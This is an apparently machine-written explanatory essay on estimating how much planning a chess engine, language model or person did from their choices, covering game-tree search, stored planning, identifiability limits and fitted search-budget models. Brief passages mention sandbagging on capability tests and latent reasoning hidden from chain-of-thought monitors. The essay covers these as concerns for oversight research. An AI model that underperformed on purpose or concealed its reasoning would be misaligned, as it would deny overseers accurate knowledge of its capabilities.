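# Estimating How Much Planning an AI System Did from Its Behavior

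## What counts as planning, and what an observer sees

Planning means choosing an action by working out and comparing the consequences of possible future actions at the time of the decision. A chess player who thinks through an exchange before capturing is planning, and so is a navigation program that compares routes before the car moves. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes planning in people as "internal and inherently unobservable", and most users of an AI system can't observe its planning either. They see moves, answers and sometimes written reasoning, and have to infer from these how much computation produced them. Psychologists have tried to do this with chess players since the 1940s, and researchers now try it with chess programs and language models.

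Estimating how much an agent plans can help predict what it will do. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to work out. An observer who ignores the agent's limits will conclude that its preferences have changed. Knowing how far ahead the agent searches lets the observer predict its next route, and could even let them help it with a well-placed hint. The estimate may also help measure skill, since better players may be looking further ahead.

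There are two more reasons to estimate planning in AI systems. Developers who read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble want to know whether the model did more reasoning than the text shows. Testers who record a low score on a dangerous task want to know whether the model reached its limit or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Searching a game tree

The basic vocabulary comes from game-playing programs, and most of the ideas are already in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). The possible moves from any position, the possible replies to each, and so on form a tree. A ply is one move by one player. Search depth is the number of plies a planner looks ahead, and search breadth is the number of alternative first moves it considers.

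The tree grows very fast. Shannon put the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10^120. A planner therefore has to stop early and score the positions where it stops, using an evaluation function that quickly estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead. Shannon's version counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes small corrections for features such as weak pawns.

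In a made-up chess position, it is White's move, material is level, and only the pieces count. White is considering two moves. The queen can capture a knight that a black pawn defends, or White's knight can jump to a square where it attacks a rook and a bishop at once (a fork), and Black has time to save only one of them.

| White's first move | Score after one ply | Black's reply | Possible scores after White's next move | Best for White |
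|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 | Pawn takes queen | −6 or −5 | −5 |
| Queen takes knight | +3 | Some other move | +3 or +4 | +4 |
| Knight forks | 0 | Saves the rook | 0 or +3 | +3 |
| Knight forks | 0 | Saves the bishop | 0 or +5 | +5 |

A one-ply planner scores the position right after its own move. The capture gives +3 and the fork gives 0, so it captures, and loses its queen. A three-ply planner starts at the far end of the tree and works back. White chooses on the last ply, so each line keeps its highest score, as in the right-hand column. Black chooses on the ply before and will pick the reply that leaves White with the lowest score, which is −5 after the capture and +3 after the fork. White therefore plays the fork. Passing scores back up the tree this way, taking the highest on one's own turn and the lowest on the opponent's, is called minimax backup. Shannon warned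 that a program misjudges the position in the same way if it stops halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is "for a moment, a queen ahead".

A planner's budget is the amount of computation it uses on a decision. Researchers can measure it in plies, in positions examined, or, as Jacob and colleagues do, in the running time of whatever procedure the planner uses. With a fixed budget, a planner that looks further ahead must consider fewer moves at each turn. If every turn offers 30 moves, a planner that follows all of them reaches 27,000 positions at a depth of three plies. A planner that follows only three moves per turn can look nine plies ahead and reach fewer than 20,000 positions at that depth.

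### Planning done in advance

A player can also choose well without searching at all. Shannon imagined a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every chess position, so that a machine would only have to look it up. Nobody could build one for roughly 10^43 positions, but neural networks come close to the idea. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches, score about 15 billion combinations of position and move, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a network to predict the scores. The network rates each legal move and plays the one with the best rating, with no explicit search. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it was doing more than looking up entries.

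This is stored planning, which reuses the results of earlier computation, usually training, at decision time without new search. The networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, acquire it slightly differently. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the engine plays training games against itself using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and visits the promising ones more often. Training then pushes the network's immediate choice of moves toward those visit counts. People do something similar. Kuperwajs and colleagues distinguish decisions made by simulating what would happen from habitual decisions based on what worked before, and they note that the habitual system may learn from the results of earlier simulations.

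Stored planning is the main difficulty in inferring planning from behavior, because a move that looks like the product of deep search may come from search that ended months earlier. The boundary is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, cite evidence that Leela's network does some learned look-ahead internally, within a single evaluation of the board. A system with "no explicit search" in the program around its network may therefore still look ahead inside the network.

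### How a language model computes

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the text and runs again. In the standard design, the transformer, the number of steps that must happen one after another in a pass is nearly constant, however hard the question. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on this number for Google's Gemma 3 models. At each model's maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 elementary steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest.

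A model can take more sequential steps by writing out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought, and each token of it adds a forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the last. Planning may well be serial in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some general planning problems are beyond any circuit with few sequential steps, so a model should struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. But the theory concerns what happens as problems grow, so it can't be used to calculate how many plies of chess fit into 11,662 steps.

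### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Playing strength is the usual yardstick for results in chess, and its unit is the Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, and one rated 200 points above is expected to score 76%. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. For this reason, Miłosz and colleagues decline to call such networks grandmasters.

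People who ask how much a system thought may mean any of four things: how good its play is, how much computation it spent on this decision, the most it could have spent, or how much reasoning it displays. A rating measures only the first. For any two of these, a system can be high on one and low on the other.

A system can do less planning than it is capable of, as the chess engine Leela shows. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's network rated 2292 when it chose moves without search and 2858 with 400 simulations of search per move. That difference predicts that the version with search would score about 96% against the version without it. An observer who saw only the version without search would have badly underestimated the engine.

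More computation also doesn't guarantee a better move. *Chessformer* (2026) compares a newer Leela network, which uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, with the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, which uses 427 billion. The newer network was rated higher, at 2374 against 2299. How a program divides its time also matters. Stockfish was rated 2711 when it had 50 milliseconds for each legal move separately and 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, though the total time was about the same. Miłosz and colleagues describe findings that a Leela network often computes the winning move of a puzzle in its middle layers and then overrides it with a safer one in the last layer.

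Even a system capable of little computation can play some games perfectly. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary shows which side is winning. Shannon mentions a machine, built by 1950, that used this rule to play perfectly. The machine could not have searched deeply, but the rule made deep search unnecessary.

The reasoning a person or system displays is also distinct from the computation behind it. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to narrate their thoughts while choosing a move. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the narrations showed no differences between stronger and weaker players, whose moves differ greatly in quality. A language model that answers at once displays no reasoning, yet it still runs a full forward pass of thousands of sequential steps to produce the first token of its answer.

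The limit on how much unwritten reasoning a model can do can also rise without any change in its visible output. Latent-reasoning models feed their internal state back into themselves instead of writing words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate that the number of sequential steps hidden from a reader in these models is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. Ten latent steps therefore allow up to ten times as much unwritten reasoning as one. Looped models, which run the same layers several times per token, have a similar effect.

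This became a practical worry in 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance while leaving less of its "thinking" visible. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant reason Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but they consider the cause unclear.

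### What an observer has to work with

An observer can nearly always see a system's choices. In the worked example, a player who forks is not a one-ply planner using those piece values. The position is therefore a diagnostic case, one where planners with different budgets would choose differently. It does not separate every budget, because a two-ply planner would foresee the loss of the queen and also play the fork. A one-ply planner might play it too if its evaluation function gives credit for forks. How much choices can reveal about planning, even in principle, is a separate question.

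Response times provide some further evidence of how much a person planned. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million Lichess games in which players took longer on positions where planning would help more, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish. The pattern was stronger among stronger players. Software's response time also depends on the hardware and how busy it is. For a language model, the token count is a more direct measure because it gives the number of forward passes, but it doesn't show what the passes were for, and it misses any looping inside them.

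Written reasoning is the most informative record because it may include the moves a model considered and the replies it expected. Its value depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have to test faithfulness separately.

The last kind of evidence comes from changing the conditions and measuring the effect on performance. Psychologists have made chess players move under time pressure or count backwards while thinking, to disrupt search without affecting pattern recognition. Experts' play suffered more than novices', which suggests that their advantage comes partly from search, although Kuperwajs and colleagues also list studies that found no difference in search between the two groups. The equivalent for a language model is to forbid written reasoning or limit its length, and for a chess engine it is to turn off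 search. These interventions require some control over the system, which an observer with only a record of past games or answers does not have.

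## What choices alone can and cannot show

An observer with a record of choices has four unknowns to work out at once: what the agent wants, how it scores a situation at a glance, how far it searches, and how random its choices are. A simple model puts them together. A planner with evaluation function h and search depth d gives each move m a score Q(m) by minimax backup, and plays m with probability proportional to

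exp(Q(m) / τ).

The noise level τ sets how reliably the planner follows its scores. When τ is close to zero, it nearly always plays the top-scoring move, and when τ is large, it plays almost at random. The agent's goals affect its play through h, which scores positions by the agent's own standard. The observer sees only the positions and moves.

Different combinations of the four can produce the same moves. If the scores and τ both double, every probability stays the same, which is harmless because only the units have changed. Other ambiguities matter more. For example, a chess player who passes up a pawn sacrifice may have missed the attack that follows, seen it and thought it weak, or just preferred a quiet game.

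A quantity is identifiable if enough data could in principle determine its value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Both face the problem that many sets of preferences explain the same behavior, and both start by assuming that people choose rationally. That assumption doesn't help to measure planning, because it fixes the amount of planning in advance.

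### Trading search for evaluation

Search depth and evaluation can substitute for each other exactly. Let B be one ply of minimax backup. It turns any evaluation function g into a new one, Bg, which scores each position by the value of g after the best move for the side to play.

1. A one-ply planner scores a move by applying h to the position right after it.
2. A two-ply planner also considers the replies, so it applies Bh to that position. Each further ply adds another B, and a planner of depth d applies h backed up d − 1 times.
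3. Call this backed-up function h'. It gives one number to each position, so it is itself an evaluation function.
4. A one-ply planner using h' therefore gives every move the same score as a d-ply planner using h. The two make the same choices, and if they have the same noise, they make the same mistakes equally often.

In the worked example, the evaluation function h counted pieces, and the three-ply planner's backed-up scores were −5 for taking the knight and +3 for the fork. A one-ply planner whose evaluation function gives those two positions −5 and +3 directly also plays the fork. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same identity for a single agent that collects rewards over time. They also note that an agent with the true value of every state needs only one step of lookahead to act optimally, so even perfect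 play is compatible with a search depth of one.

The two planners agree at every position, including untested ones, so more data can't distinguish them. However, a deeper planner can't always replace a one-ply planner. If two moves lead to different positions with exactly the same continuations, any deeper planner must score the moves equally, but a one-ply planner may prefer one of them. A record of choices can therefore be evidence against deep search, but it can never rule out a depth of one if the evaluation function can be anything.

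The one-ply planner does less work only if it already has h'. If it searches two further plies every time it evaluates a position, it is a three-ply planner. If training has built h' into a network, the planner does very little computation at decision time. Searchless chess networks rely on this kind of stored planning. Depth also doesn't determine the amount of computation. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) describes two ways to compute the same lookahead policy when the rules of the environment are known. One is a tree search from the current state. The other is dynamic programming over a table of states, which takes time proportional to the depth.

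An observer can therefore identify search depth only by restricting what the evaluation function can be. In the worked example, the fork was evidence of deeper search only because the evaluation function was limited to counting pieces. Jacob and colleagues recovered the budgets of simulated maze agents almost perfectly, but they knew the form of the agents' evaluation function because they had written it.

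### Goals and simplicity

Inferring an agent's goals from its behavior has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. They show that even if an observer already knew the agent's behavior π in every situation, every reward function R could still be paired with a planner p that satisfies p(R) = π, because p could be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

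Some of these pairs are absurd but very simple. The agent may want nothing and produce π by rote. It may get a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. It may even have the opposite reward function and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward. If the agent is a grandmaster, the rote explanation is Shannon's dictionary of correct moves, while the explanation by immediate reward describes a player who wants only to make the current move and so never looks past it. Neither explanation involves any lookahead, so the ambiguity about the agent's goals is also an ambiguity about whether it plans.

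When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given such a program for any pair that fits, running the pair's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs therefore need programs at most a few lines longer than that one. Adding two minus signs to a reasonable pair also produces another pair that fits, in which the agent has the opposite goal but acts against it. In a talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which imply that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one possible.

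Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They state this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because an explanation can contain more information than the behavior and still be the shortest way to generate it. For example, a few physical laws and a starting state can be the shortest description of a long series of events. But even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, the mirror image is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives only a slight reason to reject it.

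One possible fix is to count an explanation's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding either the running time or its logarithm, but neither rules out the rote explanation, because it runs about as fast as the behavior it reproduces. The choice between the two measures would matter a lot for estimates of depth, and the agent's moves can't show which is right. If each position counts as one step, a search of 27,000 positions adds about 15 bits to an explanation on the logarithmic measure and 27,000 on the other. An observer who uses the logarithm will therefore readily believe in deep search, while one who uses the plain running time will prefer a stored evaluation function even if it takes thousands of extra bits to write down.

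An observer can still predict behavior despite these limits. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever data comes in, and that either can be used for prediction. The choice between them does matter to someone who wants to know how much computation produced a move, or what the agent would do with half as much time.

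### Replies that add assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the inference is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call is consistent with both explanations, although the goals are opposite and the calculations differ. If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the matter, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards and assume she wants the same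 thing then.

Researchers have mainly responded by stating such assumptions explicitly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent has one of a known set of goals and plans with a version of A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore promising states first. They also assume that the agent stops searching after a random number of states, carries out its partial plan and then plans again. With the planner specified this closely, an observer can infer goals even from failure. In one case, an agent uses up its first key to get closer to a blue gem, without accounting for two other keys it needs to collect. The method still infers that the blue gem was its goal. This behavior would be hard to explain with a model that allowed only good plans.

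Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to infer the goals and the depth together. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model has several decision rules that share one reward function but sum it over different numbers of steps, and it mixes these rules according to the situation. It also excludes a term that other methods allow, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function Φ from one state to the next. With an unlimited horizon this term leaves the best behavior unchanged. Over a window of n steps, however, the changes cancel except at the two ends and leave

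γ^n Φ(last state) − Φ(first state),

where γ is the discount per step. The value at the last state works as an evaluation function hidden inside the reward, the same substitution as in the proof above.

The model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model with an unlimited horizon. This is only weak evidence about how far ahead people looked. A network trained to copy the participants, with no reward function or planning, did better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The depths also describe how the decision rules were trained. The rules do not search when they act, and each has its own learned estimate of what lies beyond its window. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure.

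Inferences from choices alone are only as reliable as their assumptions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far an agent may depart from each standard behavioral model before the inferred reward function becomes inaccurate. An observer therefore needs independent evidence that the assumed planner is close to the real one.

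### What a few good positions are worth

Once an observer has settled on particular models, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Each choice multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that choice. The made-up numbers below give each player's chance of choosing the move a deep planner would prefer in a diagnostic position, where a shallow planner would prefer a different move.

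| Player | Familiar diagnostic position | Unfamiliar diagnostic position | Non-diagnostic position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep planner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Shallow planner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shallow planner that has memorized the familiar positions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A deep choice in a diagnostic position multiplies the odds of deep against shallow by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a shallow choice divides them by 4. If a player makes five deep choices in six such positions, the evidence favors depth by 4^5 / 4 = 256 to 1. An observer who began at even odds would then be 99.6% sure of depth, and one who began at 100 to 1 against it would be about 72% sure. In a non-diagnostic position the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even a thousand such choices leave the odds unchanged. A long record of ordinary games may therefore contain very little evidence about depth.

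If the six positions were familiar, the player with the memorized answers fits the results as well as the deep planner does. Starting from equal odds among the three players, the observer would then assign 49.9% to the deep planner, 49.9% to the memorizer and 0.2% to the ordinary shallow planner. The same six results on unfamiliar positions would favor the deep planner over the memorizer by 256 to 1.

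The figure of 256 also depends on the assumed probabilities. If a shallow planner would find the deep move half the time, perhaps because the move looks natural, the evidence shrinks to 1.6^5 × 0.4, or about 4 to 1. The calculation also treats the six choices as independent. If the right move in all six positions depends on a fork, a one-ply player whose evaluation function rewards forks could get all of them right, because the six positions would effectively repeat the same test.

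### Getting more information from choices

The most direct improvement is to choose situations in which each depth leads to a different action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, do this for a different kind of depth, the number of rounds of "I think that you think" in a game. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, and so on. They criticize a negotiation game from earlier research in which two players each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their claims total more than the pool. If a level-0 player claims 7 items out of 10, level 1 claims the remaining 3, and level 2 claims 7 again. A claim of 7 could therefore come from either a level-0 or a level-2 player.

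Researchers built a five-player game in which each level of reasoning from 0 to 9 has a different right choice: 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes jumps upward, a player can't find the right choice just by subtracting 3 at each level. When told how deeply its opponents reasoned, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact answer 41.1% of the time and was within one level of it 97.8% of the time. Across the games, the researchers traced its errors to stopping one level early, not to miscalculating responses. The result shows whether a model can reach a given depth when told what is needed, but not how deeply it would reason unprompted.

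Testing a system in unfamiliar situations guards against memorized answers. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in a well-known game so that the published solution was no longer the best choice. But unfamiliar situations can't rule out stored planning in general, because a learned evaluation function can carry over to new positions, as it did in the searchless chess network.

Varying the difficulty gives a curve instead of a single score. *CubeBench* (2025) gave language models Rubik's Cube problems whose solutions took different numbers of moves. GPT-5 did well on problems of one to four moves, Grok-4 could handle one move but did much worse at two, and every model scored zero at eight. The curves separate models that a test using only one-move problems would have rated about equal, although the models are now more than a year old and the limits are out of date. Scores may fall at greater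 depth because a model's search is limited or because it loses track of the state of the cube.

Varying the time limit changes how much an agent can compute but not its goals or knowledge. With less time, a one-ply player with a stored evaluation function should lose little, whereas a player who searches should start to miss the deeper moves. But a change in choices reveals a change in depth only if the evaluation function stays the same under both time limits. Otherwise, as the equivalence proof shows, a one-ply player could imitate both records by using a different function under each limit. Even with a fixed function, the change in depth is easier to determine than the depth itself. A planner that goes from four plies to two may produce the same records as one that goes from three to one and has a different evaluation function.

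Economists use similar remedies to estimate the discount factor, the weight that people give to future payoffs. Discounting differs from a depth limit because a person who discounts still counts every future step, but gives later steps less weight. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), choices alone do not identify the discount factor either. One remedy is to find something that changes future payoffs but not present ones, such as the expected quality of upcoming games for a console. Shoppers who care about the future will respond to it. In general, this narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values rather than a single one. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead restricts the shape of the payoff function, much as someone studying chess might restrict the evaluation function to piece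 values.

Sometimes the informative situation never comes up unless the observer creates it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) constructs pairs of simulated environments that differ only if the agent runs a test in the last room of a corridor. The agent's usual routine is just to walk down the corridor, and no amount of data from that routine can distinguish the two environments. An experimenter planning ahead finds the test only by looking at least as many steps ahead as the corridor is long. Records of ordinary play can also lack informative situations, in which case the observer has to set problems that create them.

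### Successes and failures

Suppose solving a problem takes at least C units of computation. A system that solves it without guessing must have benefited from at least that much. If the problem is also new, meaning that no stored result gives the answer with little computation, most of the computation took place at decision time. Guessing is easier to rule out than the use of stored results. In a position with 30 legal moves, only one of them good, a random player picks the good move with probability 1 in 30, and does so in three such positions in a row with probability 1 in 27,000.

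The hard part is knowing C. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) simulates planners that must complete a chain of construction steps before they can reach their goal. A planner that looks H steps ahead succeeds exactly when the chain is shorter than H. An observer who considered only such planners and saw a system complete a nine-step chain would conclude that it looked at least ten steps ahead. But another planner in the same study solves chains of every length, because its scoring includes a term for capabilities that does not depend on how far it looks ahead. The minimum of ten holds only for planners without that term.

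Real problems have such shortcuts too, like the rule for Nim. In rare cases the models in *CubeBench* stopped searching and used the Beginner's Method, a fixed procedure people learn for solving a Rubik's Cube. It takes many moves but no deep lookahead, so a model can solve a cube without searching as deep as the shortest solution. Proofs of minimum computation usually don't help, because they apply to whole families of problems, and the answer to any single problem can always be built into a program. In practice C is a judgment about which shortcuts the system could have had, and anyone who bases an estimate on C should list them.

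Failure does not set a corresponding maximum. A system may fail because it searched too little, searched deeply with a poor evaluation function, misunderstood the problem, or used only part of its budget, as Leela does when its search is turned off. Repeating the test measures the failure rate under those conditions more precisely, but inferring a limit from that rate also requires assuming that the system used its full capacity. A system that stops trying above a certain difficulty produces the same failure rates as one that has reached its limit there.

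## Fitting a search model with an unknown budget

In their latent inference budget model, Jacob and colleagues make explicit all the assumptions an observer has to make. They specify a complete search procedure, leave its running time unknown, and look for the running times that make an agent's recorded choices most probable. The running time is the budget, and it is "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The same calculation can also estimate the agent's goals.

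### Noise that ignores difficulty

Researchers usually describe imperfect choices with the Boltzmann model, which gives action a in state s a probability proportional to

exp(β · R(s, a)).

Here R(s, a) is the true value of the action, and β is a rationality parameter, the inverse of the noise level τ. The Boltzmann model uses the true values, as if the agent had evaluated every action perfectly and then made random errors in choosing one. A noisy planner follows the same rule but uses the scores from its limited search.

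This causes trouble in the maze with the two stars. Suppose the orange star is worth 3, the blue star is worth 2, and β is 2. The model then predicts that the agent will go to the orange star 88% of the time. If we rearrange the walls so that the route to the orange star is just as long but much harder to find, the prediction is still 88%, because the values haven't changed. A real agent might take the orange star in ten easy mazes and the blue star in ten hard ones. The β that best fits those twenty choices is zero, which would mean the agent chooses at random, even though its choice depends entirely on whether the maze is easy or hard.

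Some versions let β vary with the situation. But as long as β isn't negative, the better of two options still gets at least half the probability, so the model can't describe an agent that reliably heads for the blue star, the worse option, in hard mazes. An agent that looks five steps ahead can behave this way if its search reaches the blue star in every maze but reaches the orange star only in the easy ones.

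### A budget for every move

The budget model breaks each choice into two steps. Agent i first draws a budget b from its own distribution p_i(b). It then runs the search procedure π, stops at b, and picks an action using whatever the search has found so far. The observer sees only the action, so its probability is a sum over all the budgets that could have led to it:

P_i(a | s) = Σ_b p_i(b) · π(a | s; R, b).

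To fit the model, Jacob and colleagues add up the logarithms of this probability for every recorded choice. They then look for the reward function R and the budget distributions that maximize the total. All the agents share one reward function, such as winning at chess, and differ only in their budgets. An "agent" can also be a group, such as all the players in one rating band.

For a made-up example, take chess positions in which a one-ply search favors capturing a defended knight and a three-ply search favors a fork. Suppose a player forks 10% of the time after a one-ply search and 90% of the time after a three-ply search. The record shows forks in 70 out of 100 such positions. If w is the share of moves with a three-ply budget, then

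0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.7,

so w = 0.75. Bayes' rule then gives the likely budget behind each single move. A fork came from a three-ply search with probability 0.75 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 96%, and a capture came from a one-ply search with probability 75%. MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* describes the method as finding "the step where the agent stopped planning". That is too neat, since the fit gives only probabilities for where the agent stopped.

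A player who always searches three plies but slips 30% of the time would produce the same record in these positions. The two players would differ in non-diagnostic positions, where both searches favor the same move. The player with the varying budget would choose that move 90% of the time, and the three-ply player 70%. An observer therefore needs some non-diagnostic positions to measure the noise.

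Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for each budget in the sum by using anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they stop. An anytime algorithm passes through a series of internal states f_1, f_2, …, f_t. It computes each state from the one before in a constant amount of time, and it can choose an action from any of them. A single run with a budget of 100 steps therefore also produces the state for every smaller budget. Running each budget from 1 to 100 separately would take 5,050 steps.

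### Mazes, colors and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks, with a different search procedure for each. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. They compared the model with a Boltzmann model in the mazes and the color game, and in chess with another model of how people use search.

| Task | Budget of zero | Same budget for everyone | Rival fit | Fitted budgets |
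|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Color game, players grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Color game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by time control | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

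The maze agents were simulated, and each maze had five exits with different rewards. An agent with a budget of b looked b moves ahead, scored the squares it could reach by their distance from the exits and the exits' rewards, and favored the first move toward the best square. Jacob and colleagues generated routes from five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves, then recovered the budgets almost perfectly from the routes. The Boltzmann model's β did not differ significantly among the five agents.

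The gap in accuracy, 44% against 20%, is harder to interpret. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain why all the models without fitted budgets did worse than that. Jacob and colleagues attribute the fitted model's remaining errors to its estimates of the rewards. But the simulated agents also chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have missed some of their moves.

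The data for the color game come from people playing 46,994 rounds in 948 games. A speaker sees three patches of color and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. "Purple" is little help if two of the patches are purple, so a speaker who thinks about the listener may call the target "blue" instead. The budget is the number of steps of this kind of reasoning. With a budget of zero, speakers and listeners take words literally. With a budget of one, the speaker favors words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right patch.

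All the models guessed the target from the speaker's words about equally well. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the models with fitted budgets did slightly worse than the literal model, but the budgets themselves looked more sensible. Reasoning about the listener appeared only in the hardest rounds, where the colors were most alike. The weakest pairs of players were fitted as entirely literal, and stronger pairs as only partly literal.

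However, the link with skill comes partly from how skill and budget are measured. Jacob and colleagues ranked the pairs by how often they won, and a pair wins when the speaker's words lead the listener to the target. In the model, words that single out the target also count as a sign of deeper reasoning. A speaker who just knows more color names could therefore be assigned a larger budget.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search and measured the budget as the number of positions added to the tree. They first trained a network on about 6 million moves from Lichess to predict people's moves and evaluate positions. They then fitted budgets to a smaller set of games by players rated 800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time control, which ranged from under half a minute to 25 minutes or more.

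### What the chess budgets measure

The gain in prediction is small. With players grouped by rating, the lead over the rival fit is 0.40 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. That lead would be clearly more than chance only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 600 moves. The other two groupings add little support because they use the same test moves. Giving every player a search of 100 positions, with no fitted budgets, raised accuracy from 42.06% to 43.64%, about three-quarters of the total improvement from modeling search.

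The correlations are therefore the main reason to read these numbers as amounts of planning. They fit the evidence on how long chess players think, and according to MIT News, such evidence gave the researchers the idea for the method. The correlation with time control is the most convincing, because a clock limits how long people can think. But people choose their time controls, so players of fast and slow games may also differ in what they know.

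The correlation with rating is weaker evidence because Jacob and colleagues learned a single evaluation function for all players and froze it before fitting the budgets. Suppose a player rated 2100 searches no further than one rated 900 but judges positions better. The model can't represent better judgment, so it can fit the stronger moves only with a larger budget. A researcher couldn't detect this error from the moves alone, because better evaluation can produce exactly the same moves as more search.

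The rival fit keeps the amount of search fixed and varies how much weight the search gives to the network's initial assessment of each move. With a very large weight, the player follows that assessment, and with a weight of zero, only the values found by search count. The fitted weight fell as ratings rose and games got longer. Whether stronger players appear to search more positions or to trust their search more therefore depends on which model is fitted, and the two models differ in accuracy by those 48 moves.

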